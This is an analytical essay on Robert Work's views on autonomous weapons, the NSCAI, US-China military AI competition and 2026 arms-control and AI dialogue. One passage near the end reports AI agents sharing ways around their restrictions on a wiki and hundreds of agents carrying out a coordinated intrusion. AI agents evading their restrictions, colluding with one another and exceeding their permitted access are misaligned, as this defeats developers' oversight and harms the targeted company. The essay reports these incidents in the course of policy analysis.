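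His paper leaves out the opposite case, in which automation contributes to a mistaken attack. In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile. The operators had about a minute to decide. Ten days later Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A Defense Science Board review in 2005 found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

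The paper names Patriot as a system that can quickly revert to human control, which it calls especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. It also says that weapons with autonomous functions have been "used safely and reliably in combat for eight decades". Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft contradict that. They also count against the ICRC's faith in supervision, since people were supervising Patriot and did not prevent them. Work was on the board of Patriot's maker when he wrote the paper, but his biography in it doesn't mention the position. The omission doesn't prove a motive, but readers should have been told.

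Work could reply that better software might have recognised the Tornado, which would be consistent with his call for more testing and training. At an NSCAI meeting in January 2021, he described the idea that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes as a hypothesis, and said it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue" that hypothesis. This is a good argument for research and trials, but it doesn't justify using the weapons before the results are known.

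Part of the dispute with the campaign is over what a ban would cover. Work described its target as a weapon that is unsupervised, independent of human direction and self-targeting, and said no such weapon exists. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, agreed that the weapons were still in the future and said this was why the ban should come first. The usual definition is much wider. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that it includes ordinary systems that have existed for decades, so a ban based on it could cover some existing missile defences. Work has a point there, but he goes too far in saying that a ban would stop AI from helping analysts and pilots find targets, because a rule requiring meaningful human control would still let a person use such help.

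Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who supports a ban, worries that terrorists or brutal governments could use large numbers of cheap drones for mass killing. He told Breaking Defense that Work should propose treaty language that would allow the beneficial uses and prevent this one. The principles in Work's 2021 paper barely address this danger because they cover how a responsible military should behave and do nothing to restrain an irresponsible one.

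The NSCAI, with Work as vice chair, agreed with him. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 report, it opposed a global ban and judged that existing Pentagon procedures could keep these weapons safe and lawful. It found little evidence that rivals had equally rigorous procedures, and it thought compliance with arms control for AI weapons could not yet be technically verified. It did not expect Russia or China to keep any promise they made. In response to Russell's worry, it proposed funding research on preventing proliferation, including ways to stop unauthorised users from operating or reprogramming the weapons.

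China gave some grounds for this distrust by endorsing a ban on using fully autonomous weapons while reserving the right to develop and build them. The campaign replies that national policies are not enough and only new international law can deal with the risks. A treaty might also restrain the many states that would buy such weapons rather than invent them, even if Russia and China cheated.

### Nuclear launch

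The commission took almost the opposite view of unverifiable promises about nuclear weapons. It recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise a nuclear strike, and press Russia and China to do the same. It conceded that nobody could verify such pledges but thought they could still be stabilising. They might ease fears of a surprise attack launched by a machine, and a country confident that its rivals are not automating their launch decisions has less reason to automate its own.

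The commission called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", which is not quite right, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by cheating even when it trusts the other. Here, trust removes most of the motive to cheat. The risk of being cheated also explains why the commission could favour one unverifiable promise and oppose another. The United States loses little by keeping its own launch decisions in human hands even if Russia cheats, but it could lose a battle if it alone gave up autonomous weapons.

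Work told the Johns Hopkins conference that an AI system able to launch nuclear weapons "on certain parameters" was far more alarming than any individual weapon. If a skeet destroys the wrong vehicle, commanders can investigate afterwards, but a mistaken nuclear launch may leave no chance to correct anything. He also worried about the advice AI systems might give, and imagined one in a Chinese command centre reporting that the Americans were about to attack and recommending a pre-emptive strike.

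A pledge that only humans will authorise nuclear strikes doesn't remove the danger of a false warning, because a leader who trusts the warning is still a human giving the order. The NSCAI wanted AI to help with early warning, partly to eliminate false alarms. The US *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 went further than the NSCAI's recommendation, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not mention the information behind that decision, and Russia was not a party to it.

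### Policy in late 2026

The directive is under revision again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, required the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

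Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and warned that an adversary might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. The two Patriot cases show that friendly fire can happen even when no enemy is trying to fool the software.

Definitions have also become a practical problem. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the Pentagon's break with Anthropic partly to a mismatch between the company's term, "fully autonomous weapons", and the directive's term, "autonomous weapon systems". They also complain that the Senate's draft defence bill has dozens of pages of detailed rules, written with little understanding of how much autonomy weapons already have. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising around these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to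 firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in the autumn.

International talks have moved more slowly. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. In the UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said these included a requirement for both human judgment and control. The text thus combined Work's preferred term with his opponents'. Russia accepted human control but wanted each state to decide what form it took, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute.

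The full conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported a large majority for binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the two countries weakened the proposal, which started as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By half past three on the last morning, Russia's objections had led states to remove the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold favours a treaty, but an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), confirms that states replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and gave themselves two years.

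The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The wording has a discouraging precedent. The previous review conference, in 2021, also told states to "elaborate, by consensus", as Stop Killer Robots noted at the time.

Work had argued that Russia would not honour a ban. Russia then refused even to negotiate one, and the United States, which Work wanted to lead on international norms, helped to weaken the text. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did so and secured a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

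## Competition with China and the National Security Commission on AI

Work's case against a weapons treaty assumes that the United States is in a long contest with rivals who would exploit any restraint it accepted. In 2019, he wrote about the main rival, China, with Greg Grant, who had directed the Third Offset's senior panel, according to Small Wars Journal's *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025). They argued that China had its own strategy to offset American technology, much as the United States had used technology to offset Soviet numbers.

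### China's offset strategy

In 1993, after the Gulf War, President Jiang Zemin told the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions", which Chinese planners expected to be short, intense and dominated by guided weapons. Two humiliations made the task urgent. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the Taiwan area, and China could not track them. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Chinese leaders refused to believe it was a mistake.

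In their CNAS paper, Work and Grant divide China's military effort into three phases. In the first, inferiority, the PLA looked for ways to beat a better-equipped opponent while it caught up. In the second, rough parity in guided munitions and battle networks would let China deter the United States from intervening near the Chinese coast. In the third, superiority, China would push American forces back from the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, to the second, which includes Guam. Chinese defence spending rose by at least 620 percent in real terms between 1996 and 2015.

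They also identify five lines of effort. One is industrial espionage, combined with "civil-military fusion", the sharing of technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. In *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), an interview with the journal Strategic Studies Quarterly, Work cited a Pentagon study of how long the United States and China each take to produce a new fighter. Development and production engineering took both countries about the same time, but China saved time on research and prototypes by stealing the results. The other lines are systems destruction warfare, a missile arsenal built to strike first, secret "assassin's mace" weapons held back to surprise the enemy, and world leadership in AI.

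China is also a wealthier competitor than the Soviet Union was. At its peak, the Soviet economy was about 40 percent the size of the American one, while China's had reached roughly 63 percent by 2017.

Work and Grant admit that Chinese strategists "do not explicitly describe their aims in this manner". They infer the strategy from what China has built, and the evidence supports some parts of it better than others. A country that had simply watched the Gulf War and modernised would also have moved from inferiority towards parity, bought missiles and stolen designs. China's purchases up to 2019 can't confirm the third phase, which is the alarming one, because they would look much the same if China only wanted to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

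Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"*, supports part of the argument. He observed that China often develops weapons, such as anti-ship ballistic missiles, to undercut American strengths instead of copying them. But he also wrote that the PLA was still acquiring Second Offset technologies and that its air force consisted mostly of older aircraft. The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) found the paper's arguments familiar and noted that the paper recast the Third Offset as a way to disrupt China's strategy. In 2015, most of Work's examples of the threat had been Russian.

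### Why striking first pays

Systems destruction warfare means crippling the enemy's battle network, especially its sensors, command and communications, instead of wearing down its forces unit by unit. Work's account of this has direct support in Chinese doctrine. According to Wuthnow's summary of the theory in *PLA Systems Attack*, a set of slides from the US National Defense University, an enemy "loses the will and ability to resist" once its operational system stops functioning.

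This rewards the side that shoots first. Suppose two sides have 100 launchers each, and every launcher that fires has an even chance of destroying an enemy launcher. If both sides fire together, each is left with about 50. If one side fires first, the other has about 50 left, which destroy about 25 in reply, so the attacker leads by 75 to 50. If the first salvo also damages the defender's network, so that only 20 of its 50 surviving launchers can find a target, they destroy about 10, and the attacker leads by 90 to 50.

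Work followed the same logic, saying that early advantages "compound over time" and create very high incentives for pre-emption. Ballistic missiles suit this kind of war because their crews can drive to launch points and fire with little warning, perhaps under cover of an exercise, while an air campaign needs more visible preparation. He expected China to fire first in any war because he found it hard to imagine the United States launching a surprise attack.

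CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020) calls for American forces that can survive the first salvo. They would disperse, use several communication paths and keep fighting when cut off from headquarters. Commanders would let people and machines choose their own course of action while cut off. This is much broader autonomy than letting a bomb pick out tanks.

Yet the same paper says US forces must be able to "attack effectively first", and Work wanted more long-range and hypersonic weapons. In a crisis, a network that can absorb a salvo would leave China less to gain by striking first, but weapons that threaten China's own network would give it more to lose by waiting. Work conceded that incentives for pre-emption make crises less stable. His proposal for a specialist training force, modelled on the Navy's Top Gun school, avoids this problem. The force would try to take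 down American networks in every exercise.

### Do authoritarian armies automate more?

In 2015 Work offered what he called a hypothesis about how the United States and its authoritarian rivals would use AI. He said authoritarian governments regard their people as the weak link, so they will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". The United States, he said, would use machines to make its people more effective, and people who had grown up in a democracy would win.

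His evidence was that the Soviets had intended to automate their reconnaissance-strike complex completely. He also quoted Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's General Staff, as saying that a fully robotic unit able to conduct operations independently might soon be possible.

Both examples are about plans, but a system the Soviets actually built suggests the opposite, that a government can distrust its people and distrust machines even more. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how the Soviets considered a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation in case an attack killed the leadership. They rejected it in favour of Perimeter, which left the final step to officers in a bunker.

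The Chinese evidence is mixed. The PLA's own press has for years published complaints about officers who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions, which gives its leaders a reason to want automation. But in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts worried about technical obstacles to using AI in war. China's leaders also have political reasons for caution. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that they see AI as a risk to the regime and the party as well as to international security.

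The United States has also pursued autonomy on a large scale. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's advantage in numbers. It had delivered only hundreds by the deadline, but Hegseth's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command shows that the ambition has grown. The United States wants autonomy for the usual reasons, which are to field more systems, act faster, reduce casualties and keep operating under enemy jamming, and not because it distrusts its soldiers. Those reasons apply to China too, so they probably explain its pursuit of autonomy better than its type of government does.

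By 2020 the argument had also changed. The CNAS paper on systems warfare calls autonomy a "natural step" for a military that values initiative among its junior commanders, and suggests that this could give it an advantage over an authoritarian opponent. On this view, democracies are better suited to delegating to machines. This is compatible with the earlier argument if authoritarians automate to keep control at the top and democracies automate to push it downwards, but then how much they automate no longer distinguishes them. Work was more cautious. He thought the United States had a human advantage at the start of the competition, but declined to say that it would last.

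### The commission and its targets

Congress created the NSCAI in the defence act for fiscal year 2019. NSCAI's *Final Report* quotes its mandate, which was to advance AI and related technologies in order to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Work was vice chair. The members approved the report on 1 March 2021, after two years of work.

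The report called for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, as Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported. *Final Report presents the NSCAI's strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era* (2021) summarises the commission's recommendations. The government should double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reaches $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. It should also triple the number of National AI Research Institutes, establish a National Technology Foundation, and stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

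Most of these targets lie outside the Pentagon, and Work had already argued in 2018 that the country must compete "as a nation, not just as DOD". In a joint statement quoted in GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report*, he and Schmidt stressed the need for leaders who would build the technical infrastructure and connect experiments to new ways of fighting. The Third Offset, which faded soon after Work left, had taught the same lesson.

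Work was more pessimistic about competition with China than events have so far justified. He said in 2018 that China had already reached broad parity with the United States in computer vision, machine learning and language processing, and that it planned to move ahead by 2025. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still calling the United States and China "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". Bessent has an interest in saying so, and his ranking is little evidence of who leads in weapons. Work warned that military AI is hidden inside weapons and command systems, where satellites can't count it, so nobody may know which country leads until there is a war.

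### What became of the recommendations

The commission's chip recommendations had the most effect. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52 billion for the industry and a 25 percent tax credit for building chip factories. The commission had recommended 40 percent, and Congress raised the credit to 35 percent in 2025. The commission had also urged tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Japan and the Netherlands later added their own controls. Others had also pressed for these measures, so the commission was only partly responsible for them.

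Results elsewhere were uneven. The number of National AI Research Institutes rose from seven in 2020 to 25 in 2023. Congress created a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation instead of a new foundation. In the middle of the decade, non-defence spending on AI research was roughly a tenth of the $32 billion target.

The Pentagon was hardly AI-ready by 2025 either. At the start of 2026, most of its roughly three million people still did not use Maven, its best-known AI system.

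At the start of 2026, the lead in chipmaking was still roughly two generations. The Taiwanese company TSMC had begun mass production of 2-nanometre chips, while SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was making phone processors on an extension of its 7-nanometre process without the most advanced lithography machines. But much of this lead belongs to Taiwan, which is roughly 100 miles from the Chinese coast, and a war or blockade there could cut off American access to the most advanced chips. The factories that the CHIPS Act subsidises therefore matter as much as the size of the lead.

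Washington has also become less consistent about what it denies China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200 AI chip, then one generation behind the company's best, in return for a share of the revenue. Export controls remain in place but are not part of US-China AI diplomacy. US officials kept them off the agenda when they proposed an AI alert system to China in September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

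### The arms-race criticism

Work's advice for judging the competition was to "always assume you are losing the race". This guards a single country against complacency. But if both countries follow it, each treats the other's efforts as proof that it is behind, and neither ever considers its lead large enough to justify slowing down. Secrecy makes this worse because neither side can see enough to correct an exaggerated fear.

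Some Chinese reactions to the Third Offset fit this pattern. Wood cites Ye Jianjun, a professor at a PLA academy, who called the initiative "Cold War thinking" that would harm international relations. In *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, Fan reports that Chinese defence analysts disagreed widely. Some suspected that the strategy was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, and others that it was a hoax to cover American weaknesses. A third group took it at face value, as an attempt to protect the United States and its allies through superior technology.

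If the Third Offset was a trap or a hoax, the sensible response would have been to ignore it, but China invested heavily in military AI. Work's speeches didn't necessarily cause the investment, since Wood traces the PLA's modernisation to the Gulf War and China had commercial reasons to develop AI. The Third Offset probably reinforced a rivalry that already existed.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of CNAS argued that military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race, but that belief in a race could lead competitors to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. Gallego's complaint about the hurried rewriting of Directive 3000.09 is a version of this concern.

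Focusing on China can also distract from dangers at home. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on an abandoned German wiki, sharing ways around their restrictions. Nearly 700 of the company's agents also carried out a coordinated intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. No Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in either case. Beating China would not prevent such incidents, and rushing gives developers less time to prevent them.

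Some commissioners worked for companies that could benefit from the commission's recommendations. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists Safra Catz, then chief executive of Oracle, Andrew Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, and senior AI figures from Microsoft and Google. One of the commission's recommendations was a national research infrastructure built partly on cloud computing, which all four companies sell. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* quotes Jassy urging Congress to consider the recommendations. Work also held posts at companies that sold weapons and AI to the government.

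A commission on AI could hardly have worked without people from the industry, and many of its proposals, such as the research institutes, offered these companies little direct gain. Still, executives with so much at stake should not have been setting spending targets in their own markets. After the commission ended, Schmidt founded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue its efforts, and Work joined the think tank's leadership. Its *Offset-X* (Lynch, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which Grant co-wrote, revived the "offset" label, and the think tank updated the strategy in 2025.

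Work answers the arms-race charge by appealing to deterrence. He said in 2015 that a reliable nuclear arsenal and strong conventional forces were the best way to keep competition between great powers from becoming a war. On this view, falling behind is more dangerous than competing. In 2018 he pointed out that US strategy documents called China a competitor, not an enemy, and did not treat war as inevitable.

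The answer is persuasive where China might really attack, especially over Taiwan, but it is weaker for AI than for the weapons of the Second Offset. Deterrence by denial depends on showing the opponent that an attack would fail, as Assault Breaker did. Work himself says that the full capabilities of military AI stay hidden until someone uses them. China will not be deterred by an advantage it cannot see, though it may still be alarmed if it suspects one.

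### Talks with China and Russia

Work also supported contact between the rivals. In 2015 he endorsed military cooperation with China and "a wide range of confidence-building measures". In 2018 he doubted that anyone could enforce international norms on AI. Talks do not need enforcement, however, and the commission recommended them in 2021 while opposing a weapons ban.

The NSCAI wanted the United States to raise AI in its strategic security dialogue with Russia and to create a similar dialogue with China, which had resisted one for nearly a decade. Military, diplomatic and security officials would discuss how unsafe systems could cause unintended escalation, why rigorous testing mattered and where a conventional conflict might escalate out of control. The commission was somewhat encouraged that Chinese experts had taken an active part in unofficial talks on military AI.

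The United States suspended its dialogue with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, ending the Russian half of the plan. No equivalent talks on military AI appear to have replaced the dialogue.

Progress with China has been slow but real. Officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to a new round of talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described a meeting in September as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, and both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026),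 are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

Such a channel could matter greatly in a crisis. A group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A quick message that the system had malfunctioned might prevent a war if the other side believed it.

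Lonergan points out that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. She sees them as confidence-building measures, like those of the Cold War, that could reduce the risk of accidental escalation without changing the balance of power. They also have some support in Congress. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, argued that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents in its water systems any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

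Bessent has led the talks for the United States and trade officials have been prominent on the Chinese side, whereas the commission wanted soldiers and security officials to take part. Talks led by finance and trade officials may be enough to deal with a runaway commercial model, but a clash between autonomous weapons at sea would be a matter for the two militaries.

In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The next exchange was due that month, but by early December neither side appeared to have announced that it had taken place.
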